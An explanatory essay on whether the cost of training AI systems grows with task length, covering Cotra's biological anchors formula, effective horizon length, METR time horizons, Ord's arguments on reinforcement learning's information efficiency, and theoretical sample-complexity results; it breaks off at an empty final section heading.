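# Does the cost of training an AI system grow with the length of the task?

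## What is the dispute about, and what counts as a long task?

Training a modern artificial intelligence (AI) system means adjusting it repeatedly, on examples or practice tasks, until it performs well. This takes computation, which costs money. Researchers disagree about whether that cost grows with the length of the task. If it does, a system that can carry out a months-long research project would cost far more to train than one that can answer a question in seconds. The answer matters most to people who forecast when AI could do the hardest work humans do, because one way to make such a forecast is to estimate what the training would cost and when somebody could afford it.

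Holden Karnofsky set out both sides of the disagreement in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). A system has to try a task, or watch it being done, a great many times before it learns it. A million tries at a task that takes an hour cost much more than a million tries at a task that takes a second. (Done back to back, the one-second tries would take eleven and a half days and the hour-long tries 114 years.) But many long tasks are sequences of short ones. Karnofsky gives the example of writing an essay. A system could have its million tries at reading a half-finished essay and adding a good next sentence. If it learned to do that well, it could write a whole essay by repeating the step, without ever having practised at essay length. Much therefore depends on whether the hardest and most important tasks can also be broken into short steps.

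Karnofsky was summarising a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the report's formula, training cost rises with a measure of task length. For a system ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tasks that each take days, weeks or months of thought, he put the cost at roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. He also reported that technical reviewers disputed Cotra's treatment of task length more than any other part of her analysis. Some of them thought that the important tasks were near the short, cheap end of the range, and Karnofsky was inclined to agree.

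### How training works

Training adjusts a model, which here nearly always means a neural network. A neural network is a very long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A model with more parameters needs more operations each time it runs, so training it takes more computation even with the same number of tries.

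Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of writing, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual next token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program scores each result with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model's parameters to strengthen whatever led to a high score. An attempt (often called an "episode" or "rollout" in papers) is one complete try, from start to feedback. The simplest kind of reward is an outcome reward, which comes only at the end and scores the whole attempt as pass or fail.

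In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explained to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel how pretraining differs from reinforcement learning. Bricken said that pretraining gives some signal at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the only signal may be whether the model won a chess game. For programming, the signal may be whether the code passes its unit tests, which are small programs that check another program's output. Douglas added that the model has to succeed sometimes, because otherwise there is no success to strengthen. This condition will matter for long tasks. Pretraining helps a good deal, because a pretrained model can already solve some of the tasks when reinforcement learning begins. Older reinforcement learning systems improved little for a long time at the start, while they learned the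 basics.

### Three kinds of length

People in this debate use "long task" to mean at least three different things. Suppose a billing program crashes on the last day of every month because one line of code mishandles the date. How long is the task of fixing it?

One way to measure a task's length is by the time a skilled person needs to do it. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a short essay by a writer with experience at the AI-testing organisation METR, puts a simple bug fix at about fifteen minutes. METR uses this kind of length in its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes clear that the time horizon measures how hard the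 tasks are, though readers often mistake it for the time an AI system can work alone. A note by one of the researchers behind the measure, published by METR (2026), describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace. A task's length also depends on who does it. An engineer who knows the code well might fix the bug in five minutes, but METR's hired professionals are closer to new recruits, who have to find their way around first.

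A second way to measure a task's length is by the model's own attempt, counted in steps (opening a file, running a command) or in tokens. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing the code in one go and looking up less. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that models take something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning around each. He thought the number of actions was also a reasonable measure of length, though harder to estimate.

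Suppose the model finishes the billing bug in three minutes, using fifteen actions and 20,000 tokens. Cotra would measure the same attempt in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second, which for text is about three or four words, according to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Twenty thousand tokens are roughly 15,000 words, or more than an hour of subjective time. So the job takes fifteen minutes of a person's time, three minutes of the model's running time, or over an hour of subjective time. There is no fixed ratio between these figures, and *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* includes a warning against treating human time as proportional to the number of steps an AI takes.

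The third length is the delay before feedback shows whether a change to the model helped. Cotra's version is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small adjustment made the model better or worse. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an analysis by a researcher at Epoch, describes the intuition that some tasks have much longer feedback loops than others. Someone balancing a pole on their hand learns within a fraction of a second whether a movement worked, while someone running a company may wait months or years for feedback. The delays could differ by as much as a factor of a hundred million.

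For the billing bug, this third length depends on the person who sets up the training. If she writes a test that sets the computer's date to the 31st and runs the program, the verdict arrives perhaps three seconds after the attempt ends. If she has no test and waits for the end of the month, it may take thirty days, over 800,000 times as long. The repair is the same in both cases, and the engineer would still need fifteen minutes to make it.

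A month of idle waiting takes very little computation, because the model processes nothing in the meantime. Training uses FLOP on the experience the model has to process before the result is known. If the program crashes at only one month-end in ten, a month-end without a crash is weak evidence that the repair worked, and it may take dozens of attempts to learn whether an adjustment to the model helped. The effective horizon can therefore be longer than a single attempt. It can also be shorter, if the trainer gives some reward along the way for finding the faulty file.

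We therefore can't infer the cost of training from METR's hours alone. Someone who says that a week-long task must cost far more to learn than an hour-long one needs the separate claim that the model's attempts will also be longer or its feedback slower, which will often be true.

### Training cost and running cost

A developer pays the training cost once, before anyone uses the model. The running cost (also called inference cost) is incurred each time the model attempts a task. Long tasks tend to cost more to run because they need more tokens, but this does not show that they cost more to learn. The essay-writing system in Karnofsky's example would use more computation on a long essay than on a short one even if it had learned everything it knows from single sentences. Rein told Filan in September 2025 that METR allowed its agents about 8 million tokens per task, and that on the longer tasks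 this cost at most a tenth as much as paying a suitable expert. He expected very long tasks to become expensive.

In reinforcement learning, the cost of training includes the cost of running the model. The model practises a task by performing it, so the developer pays to run every attempt, including the failures, and then to adjust the parameters. This is the simplest reason to expect long tasks to be expensive to learn, and it is why a fixed budget covers fewer of them.

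Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that o3, an OpenAI model of that year, wrote perhaps a million tokens in an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour and a half. A million such attempts would produce a trillion tokens, about a tenth of the text that Ord estimates OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. If the task instead took a working month of 167 hours, and tokens rose in proportion to human time, despite the warning above, a million attempts would produce about eleven times GPT-4's pretraining text. That would be expensive, but would cost far less than a million trillion dollars. Karnofsky's figure is higher because it assumes a far larger model and because, in Cotra's formula, a larger model also needs more data. The number of full-length attempts a model needs therefore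 matters at least as much as the length of each attempt.

Training can also raise the cost of running a model, because reinforcement learning seems to help largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more at every use. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning computation to match the gain from 100 times more running computation. He concludes that most further progress of this kind will make models more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts this framing as useful but points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that Ord's ratio is based on limited data.

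### The rival claims

The strong form of the first thesis is that training cost rises in proportion to length. If the model and the number of attempts stay the same, training on a task ten times longer should cost ten times as much. "Length" here has to mean the length of the model's own attempt or the delay before feedback, since those are what the developer pays for. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives the claim its name and a general form, in which the computation needed depends on the model's size and the task's horizon length.

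Ord's version of the argument is about information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, while pretraining provides about three bits per token even late in the process. At a million tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that a trainer can sometimes score partial success, and that one bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a stranger's online comment.

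The opposing view is that training cost depends mostly on the short skills a task uses. Once a model has those skills, extra length should add little to the cost of training, though it will still add to the cost of running the model. Experiments can test this view too, because it predicts that a model trained only on short tasks should manage longer ones built from the same skills with little or no further training.

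How far the essay example supports this depends on where the grade for each sentence comes from. Pretraining grades each sentence immediately by comparing the model's words with those a human writer chose, which rewards similarity to human writing. But the trainer may not learn whether a sentence helps the essay persuade anyone until the essay is finished. In that case, feedback on the short task of writing a sentence is delayed as long as feedback on the whole essay.

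The essay example may also apply to long tasks that can't be divided among workers, because such tasks can still be learnable one step at a time. METR requires that its tasks not split trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A hundred engineers working separately couldn't share that job. But choosing the next thing to try, given notes on what has been tried, is a short task, just as writing the next sentence is a short task for a writer with the draft in front of her. Whether a job like this can be learned one step at a time depends on how well anyone can grade the steps.

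The experiments in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* give some support to both theses. AI agents learned Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. More steps made it harder to work out which earlier decisions had led to success, as the strong thesis implies. Yet agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training.

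Much of the serious discussion falls between the two theses. Cost might have a fixed part, for the skills themselves, and a part that grows with task length. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests that a developer might instead do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so the cost of each phase would be estimated separately and added up. The paper says the proportional rule could hold for direct training on a single task, but doubts that anyone can use it to forecast the cost of advanced AI, partly because horizon length is hard to measure.

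Douglas described to Patel a trade-off that further complicates measuring the cost of training. A developer can pay people to break a skill into graded steps, so that the model gets feedback early and often, or can use more computation to train the model with only a reward at the end until it learns the same skill. For the billing bug, the first option means paying an engineer to write the test that fakes the date, and a count of FLOP leaves out her wages.

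## How did the biological anchors report make training cost depend on task length?

The report that Karnofsky summarised, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), contains the proportional claim in its most exact form, as one term in a formula. Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), by which she meant AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate the cost, she imagined a single model which, with copies at work everywhere, would make the economy grow ten times faster. She told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2021 that such an economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

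Nobody had built anything like this, so Cotra turned to biology for reference points, which she called anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another is the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Neither depends on the length of a task. Task length comes in with the approach to which she gave most weight, which assumes a neural network with roughly the computing power of a brain and calculates the cost of training it:

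training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

### The formula, term by term

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second. Cotra used a colleague's estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, which comes from counting synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and allowing one to ten operations each time one fires. She guessed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones.

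P is the number of parameters. In the large networks of 2020, each parameter was used in between one and a hundred operations per run, and Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. From these ranges she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

K × P^α is the number of separate pieces of experience needed to train a model with P parameters, and H is the length of each piece in subjective seconds. K and α are constants, and α sets how quickly the number of pieces grows with model size. If α were 1, a model with ten times the parameters would need ten times as many. According to AI researcher Rohin Shah's summary, posted in the comments under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), theory mostly supports a value of 1, while measurements on real systems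 ranged from 0.37 to 1.39. Cotra chose 0.8 as her middle value. A tenfold larger model then needs 6.3 times as many pieces of experience. Each second of experience also takes ten times the computation, so with H unchanged, the total training computation rises 63-fold.

Cotra gave Filan several examples of a piece of experience. A language model guesses one word and learns whether it was right. A StarCraft program plays for ten minutes and learns whether it won. A student works for an hour on a hard maths problem, then looks up the answer at the back of the book. An animal lives for some years and either reproduces or doesn't. In the formula, each of these is a single data point, and a model of a given size needs the same number of data points whichever kind it gets. This is why the formula makes the cost proportional to H.

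There was little evidence for that assumption. Researchers had estimated K and α mainly from systems that predict text or label pictures, where feedback is almost immediate. Shah calls it a simple assumption that an attempt lasting the whole horizon counts as one data point under the same law. He adds that fitting the law to the reinforcement learning systems of the time could change the results by a factor of about ten. That is small compared with the range Cotra considered for H, which spans a factor of a billion. But those reinforcement learning systems had horizons of minutes at most, so they provided little evidence about whether the number of data points stays the same when each one lasts a month.

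A passage quoted in the online discussion *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* confirms that Cotra's formula also has no term for the cost of running the environment, the simulated world in which a model practises. She treated the cost of collecting data as negligible too. Both omissions are harmless for next-word prediction, but they might matter for a simulated company or laboratory.

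### What is the effective horizon length?

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives Cotra's formal definition of H in full. It refines the rough idea of how much data it takes to judge a small change to a model by making H an average and requiring the judgement to reach a chosen level of confidence. If two copies of a model differed only by such a change, H would be how long, on average, you would have to watch them before you could say with that confidence which was better.

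Cotra lists several things that make the wait longer. The true result may arrive rarely, and the stand-in scores that a trainer uses meanwhile may be noisy or biased. An action may take a long time to have its effect, and the effect may depend heavily on chance. A hand of poker takes a couple of minutes, but telling a good player from a slightly better one takes thousands of hands. Some situations are rare but matter a great deal. Two driving programs might behave identically for years before a child runs into the road and they respond differently.

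Readers have complained that the units are unclear, because the report defines H as an amount of data but the formula uses it as a number of seconds per data point. The subjective second connects the two by converting a quantity of text into a length of time. This works well enough for text, but it is harder to say how much data a person processes in an hour of running a company, so the conversion there is largely a matter of judgement.

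Cotra explained H to Filan more narrowly than she had defined it. Suppose a model is learning to label pictures, and the trainer reveals whether each label was right only one time in ten. The model needs more pictures, but it can process them all at once because no guess depends on any other. To make coffee, someone has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait for it to boil and then pour before there is any result. Cotra counted the coffee task as having a longer horizon and the picture task as merely noisier. She separated the two because she was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as the ones that gave her K and α, but she could see that horizons were already growing. By her written definition, however, the picture task has a longer horizon too, since a trainer needs about ten times the data to tell whether a change helped. Including that noise in both H and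 K would therefore count it twice.

Reinforcement learning offers a more mechanical measure of the effective horizon. Trainers commonly multiply a reward by a number slightly below 1, the discount factor γ, for each step of delay before it arrives. Shah gives the effective horizon as the length of the attempt or 1/(1 − γ) steps, whichever is smaller. The second figure is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Cotra was using this measure when she told Filan that programs playing Atari games in 2015 had a horizon of seven seconds, and programs playing StarCraft and Dota 2 in 2020 had one of about five to ten minutes. The discount factor is easy to look up, but a researcher chooses it, and the resulting horizon need not match the amount of data needed to tell a better model from a worse one. In the report, Cotra puts the horizon of OpenAI's Dota program at only about two minutes.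 Since estimates for a finished, well-documented system can differ several-fold, an estimate for a system nobody has built will be much rougher.

### Pricing a model that learns new video games

The role of H is easiest to see in a small example, in which Cotra estimates what it would have cost in 2020 to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. A person needs several hours of play to get good at a new game, and she sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and sets F at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and P at 3 billion parameters. K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.

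Raising 3 billion to the power 0.8 gives about 38 million, and multiplying by 1,700 gives about 65 billion data points. Each is an hour long, so the model would play for more than seven million years in total. Each hour takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra rounds this to 2 × 10²⁵. At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she admits was optimistic for 2020, training would cost about $200 million.

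(The line printed in the report has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs. Worked out as printed, it comes to nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $3.9 billion. Only P = 3 billion gives the answer she states.)

If only H changes, training the same model on the same number of data points would cost about $65,000 with feedback after one subjective second, and about $39 billion with feedback after a working month of 167 hours. The model would still need 65 billion data points, so the monthly version would take 65 billion months of experience. The model would learn no more from each of those months than from each second in the one-second version. It is hard to believe that a model could learn so little from a month of varied experience, unless its only feedback is one verdict at the end.

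Cotra used the example to explain why, by 2020, nobody had shown a model that could teach itself a skill that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn. She thought this was unsurprising if doing so for video games, which isn't especially valuable, would cost $200 million. Her explanation is reasonable, but the lack of such a model is weak evidence for that figure, since there would probably also be no such model if the cost were $3.9 billion or if the method failed at any price. The lack is better evidence against very low estimates. Cotra considered the possibility that such a model needs only about 750 million hour-long data points, the number of bytes in a mouse's genome. Training would then cost under $3 million, and she reasoned that somebody would probably have succeeded already at that price.

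### Why Cotra thought the horizon might be months or years

Cotra expected that models trained on short horizons, with quick feedback, could take over, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the paid work people do. Her main example is a model that answers customer service calls. Its horizon is at most the few minutes a call lasts, and probably much shorter, because much of what it has to learn is how to write sensible English, for which feedback comes with every word, and a good reply seldom depends on how the whole call will turn out.

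She argued for long horizons because she thought a model that transforms the economy by itself would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. To replace workers in almost any job, it would have to learn on the job as they do. To speed up science more than tenfold, it would have to absorb new ideas without much help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with it.

This requirement is strictest for a single model that does everything. A set of narrower models, each trained in advance for its own job, would need less of the ability, and so would a model that works alongside people who supply it. Shah proposed that if teaching a model to learn turns out to be too expensive, a developer could train it directly on scientific research. If a scientist working forty hours a week takes a year to produce the equivalent of one data point, the horizon is about 2,000 hours, or 7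 million seconds, which is still long but far shorter than decades. Shah thought even this was a very conservative overestimate.

Cotra next argued that ordinary training is a poor way to produce a fast learner. Developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter by the same simple rule after each batch of examples, and it needs enormous amounts of experience. Professional StarCraft and Dota players practise for a few years, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI's Dota program on 7,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on text that would take a person some 3,000 years to read. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a much better rule by hand. She thought they would more likely have to use meta-learning, in which gradient descent slowly finds a model that has its own, quicker way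 of learning.

The comparison with human players somewhat overstates people's learning ability, since evolution has already done part of their training. Cotra allows for this elsewhere in the report, noting that babies may be born with built-in expectations about faces, language and solid objects. But it matters more for H whether meta-learning needs slow feedback, and GPT-3 was already some evidence that it doesn't. Given a few examples of a new task in its input, GPT-3 could often do the task with no change to its parameters. It had acquired this ability from predicting the next word, with feedback at every word. Text often sets up a pattern early and continues it, so a model that picks up the pattern quickly makes better predictions. Cotra knew of the result and gave it limited weight because a person could do these tasks in under a minute from a description alone, which was fair in 2020.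 The result shows that meta-learning doesn't require long horizons for simple skills, but it leaves open whether quick feedback can also produce a model that masters a profession.

Cotra's final step bases the length of the horizon on evolution. Many animals can learn things their ancestors never encountered. Dogs, for example, can learn to guide the blind or herd sheep over months of training. She infers that natural selection improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. Selection favors a gene that makes an animal learn slightly better only through the animal's survival and reproduction, and the average generation probably lasted months or years. Her default assumption, which she calls "naive", is therefore that it might take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better. She uses evolution here only to set the length of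 the feedback loop. She separately estimates that repeating all of evolution's computation would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Natural selection works only through survival and reproduction, so it takes at least a generation to favour a better learner, but a trainer can have two models learn the same unfamiliar skill and compare them after an hour. Cotra assumes a test this short is enough in her video-game example, which sets H at one hour, even though the mouse whose brain she used as a guide to the model's size evolved its ability to learn over many generations. The argument is stronger for abilities that show only over months, such as learning to run a research programme, because a short test could miss them. Cotra herself listed several ways researchers might shorten the horizon.

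### Three bands of horizon length

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. She divided this range into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand, and estimated a separate distribution of training compute for each.

| Band | Range of H | Middle value of H | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
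| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

(The report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band. That looks like a slip, since it is the middle of the medium band, and Epoch AI gives a million seconds, or 1.7 weeks.)

The three bands share the same assumptions about F, P, K and α, so the gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ comes from the horizon. The medians are rough, and Epoch AI's guide gives 10³² for the short band and 10³⁷ for the long one. Even the short band's 10³¹ FLOP would cost $100 trillion at Cotra's 2020 price, because the model is so large.

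A real task mixes skills of different lengths, and their average length can vary enormously. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next-longest skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She knew of no way to tell which was closer to the truth, and noticed that people's differing intuitions about this explained much of their disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive. In her replies to comments on the draft, she gave the short band a 20% probability, the medium band 30% and the long band 15%, and divided the rest between her other anchors and the chance that none of them was right.

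## Why would longer attempts make learning more expensive?

Cotra's formula assumes that a model needs the same number of pieces of experience whether each lasts a second or a month. Length might change that number as well. When a model learns by practising, the bill is a product:

training cost = number of attempts needed × cost of each attempt

The cost of training grows in proportion to the length of the task if longer tasks make each attempt proportionally more expensive but don't change the number of attempts needed. If a task ten times longer also needs ten times as many attempts, the cost rises a hundredfold. The model might also need fewer attempts, because each one gives it more experience to learn from, and the cost would then rise less than tenfold.

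### What each attempt costs

A model that writes a million tokens in an attempt uses at least a hundred times as much computation as one that writes ten thousand. The ratio is usually somewhat higher, because in most language models each new token takes more computation when more text precedes it. The trainer can save some of this computation by stopping failing attempts early.

Long attempts also slow training down, and a count of FLOP doesn't include this delay. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once on separate machines, but the training program adjusts the model in rounds, and each round of attempts should come from the latest version of the model. A thousand rounds take about six weeks if an attempt lasts an hour and nearly three years if it lasts a day. More machines would allow more attempts in each round but wouldn't make each attempt shorter.

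### Noise from later events

The final score of a hundred-step attempt doesn't show which actions produced it. Working this out is called credit assignment. The simplest reinforcement learning methods strengthen every action in a high-scoring attempt and weaken every action in a low-scoring one. If the model makes a good decision early on and an unrelated blunder later ruins the score, these methods weaken both. Over many attempts, the good decision turns up more often in high-scoring attempts than in low-scoring ones, so training strengthens it overall. But this takes more attempts when more happens after the decision.

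A rough calculation shows how much longer. From here on, H means the number of steps in an attempt rather than Cotra's subjective seconds. Suppose a model is choosing between two ways to start a job, and one of them adds d points to the final score on average. Each of the H later steps independently adds or subtracts a random amount with standard deviation σ, so the final score has a variance of Hσ². If the trainer tries each opening n times, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of σ√(2H/n). For the real difference to be twice the standard error, the trainer needs

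n = 8Hσ²/d²

If d equals σ, it takes 80 attempts with each opening when 10 steps follow and 800 when 100 steps follow. The attempts are also ten times longer, so the total number of steps rises a hundredfold.

Trainers can reduce this noise by using the discount factor γ to give later rewards less weight, but then the model learns little from real long-term consequences. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps after an action counts for less than 1% of its value. Trainers can also train a second model to predict the final score from any point in the attempt, and credit each action with the change in that prediction. If the predictions are good, luck a hundred steps later no longer affects the credit given to early actions. But the second model has to learn from the same delayed results, so it helps little at first.

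### When success becomes rare

Longer tasks also make it harder to meet Douglas's condition that the model succeed sometimes. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. One success therefore takes about 194 attempts on average, or 9,700 steps if every attempt runs to the end. If instead something checks each step and lets the model retry a failed one, each step takes 1.11 tries on average and the task takes about 56 steps, including retries.

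| Length of task | Chance of no mistakes | Attempts per success | Steps per success, outcome reward only | Steps per success, each step checked and retried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 35% | 2.9 | 29 | 11 |
| 50 steps | 0.5% | 194 | 9,700 | 56 |
| 100 steps | 0.003% | 37,600 | 3.8 million | 111 |

Doubling the task from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by nearly 400 without checks and by two with them.

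The checks save steps both by revealing a mistake at once and by preserving the work already done. If a check only stopped the attempt at the first mistake, and the model had to start over, the 50-step task would take about 1,930 steps. Stopping early therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of five, and keeping the finished steps cuts it by a further factor of 35. The second saving is possible only if the trainer can restore the situation before the mistake, which is easy for a file on a computer but may be impossible for an email already sent to a customer.

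These figures are for getting one success, and learning the task takes more than that. They also change as the model improves. When it gets each step right 99% of the time, 61% of 50-step attempts succeed, so rewards are no longer scarce. The figures also depend heavily on how good the model is at the start. A model that picked at random between two actions at each of the 50 steps, with only one of them right, would succeed about once in a million billion attempts. Pretraining the model first helps so much because it then starts out far better than random.

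The example also makes every mistake fatal, but people doing long jobs make mistakes constantly and correct most of them. A programmer who mistypes a name gets an error message and fixes it. A model that can catch and fix its own mistakes provides its own checks, and its chance of success falls much more slowly as the task gets longer.

### How much can one bit teach?

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord describes the same shortage of feedback in terms of information. A language model chooses its next token from a list of perhaps 50,000 or 100,000, and specifying one takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, seeing the next one provides about 11 bits. His figure of three bits applies later in pretraining, when the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text.

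Ord bases his estimate for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for an attempt in reasoning training of that period. A pass-or-fail reward then gives the model less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, which is under one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure.

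Ord adds in a footnote that a result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result conveys less information. In the 50-step example, where 99.5% of attempts fail, each result carries about 0.05 bits, or 0.001 bits per step. A check on each step, which the model passes 90% of the time, carries 0.47 bits per step, about 500 times as much. Very easy tasks also yield little information per attempt. At a 99% success rate, each result carries only 0.08 bits, so the same problem arises when training a competent model to be highly reliable.

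The argument implies that a model needs at least B attempts to learn B bits from pass-or-fail results, so the minimum number of tokens it has to write grows in proportion to the length of an attempt. Whether this makes training expensive depends on B. Suppose a pretrained model already knows a million ways of approaching a task and has to find out which one works. In principle 20 bits are enough to pick it out, so the minimum is 20 attempts, or 20 million tokens if each attempt takes a million. At the other extreme, Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, with room for some 3 × 10¹³ bits, which is far too many to learn at one bit per attempt.

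Ord concedes that a count of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. A grader who added a string of random digits to every score would send more bits without teaching the model anything more. A partial-credit score with 32 binary digits could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. His ratios are therefore poor estimates of how much more expensive learning something useful is by reinforcement learning than by pretraining.

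Ord guesses that reinforcement learning worked so well in 2024 and 2025, despite the shortage of information, because it teaches narrow skills deeply. He thinks the shortage limits the range of skills a model learns. He points to the programs that DeepMind, an AI company, trained on Atari video games. They far surpassed human players, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, a developer could afford to train a model on any one kind of long task, but would have to pay for more training for each new kind.

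The argument also includes only the information from the reward, and leaves out what a model sees during an attempt, such as error messages, the contents of files and the output of its own programs. Training on outcome rewards makes the model's actions more or less likely, but doesn't usually train it to predict what it will see next. A learner that did predict this would get information at every step, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

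### Does the number of attempts have to grow?

Mathematicians have studied learners of this kind in a simplified setting called a tabular Markov decision process. The learner is always in one of S states. It chooses one of A actions, then moves to a new state with probabilities that are fixed but unknown to it. After H steps the episode ends and the learner starts again. The setting is called "tabular" because everything the learner could need to know fits in a table with one row for each pair of state and action. A delivery robot in a building with ten rooms and four directions of travel would need 40 rows. Mathematicians ask how many episodes the learner needs to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose average reward is within a small error ε of the best possible.

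The answer depends on how the rewards are scaled. In *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Brunskill (2015) proved that the number of episodes needed must grow roughly as SAH²/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and ε the allowed error. If each step can earn up to one point, the maximum score rises with the length of the episode, so a fixed error becomes a smaller share of it. An error of one point is 10% of the maximum over ten steps but 0.1% over a thousand. If the allowed error is instead a fixed share of the maximum, εH replaces ε in the formula and the H² cancels, leaving SA/ε².

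This was odd, because researchers generally find long tasks hard. Jiang and Agarwal suggested in *Open Problem* (2018) that technical assumptions might have hidden the difficulty. One common assumption was that no step could earn more than 1/H of the total reward, which rules out an outcome reward, where the whole reward depends on the end. They wanted to limit only the total reward, and asked whether anyone could then prove that long horizons require more episodes. Later papers describe this as a conjecture that the number of episodes must grow polynomially, or as some power of H.

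Ruosong Wang and co-authors refuted the conjecture in 2020 with a method that needs a number of episodes growing only as the cube of log H. Going from 100 steps to a million would multiply this part of the bound by 27. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) explain how the proof works in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. Experience gathered under one policy helps to evaluate others, so the learner doesn't have to try each policy separately. The number of episodes needed to evaluate a list of policies grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The list has to include a nearly optimal policy for every possible environment, so a longer horizon requires a finer grid of possibilities and therefore a longer list. But the list's length grows only as a power of H, so its logarithm grows as log H.

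Rarer events matter in a longer task, but each episode also gives the robot proportionally more chances to observe them, so the task doesn't need many more episodes. Suppose one of the robot's actions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming its wheels. If the robot takes that action at every step, it will jam in only 1% of ten-step episodes but in 63% of thousand-step episodes, so in the longer task it has to learn to avoid the action. It needs to take the action a few thousand times to notice the danger, which requires hundreds of ten-step episodes but only a few episodes of a thousand steps.

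The total number of steps still grows with H. Li and colleagues note that any method needs a number of steps at least proportional to H to find a nearly optimal policy. If the number of episodes is constant and each has H steps, the total is proportional to H. So in this setting the theorems support the strong thesis about total cost, but rule out the idea that this cost must grow much faster than H. They also somewhat support Cotra's assumption of a fixed number of data points.

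### Removing the last trace of the horizon

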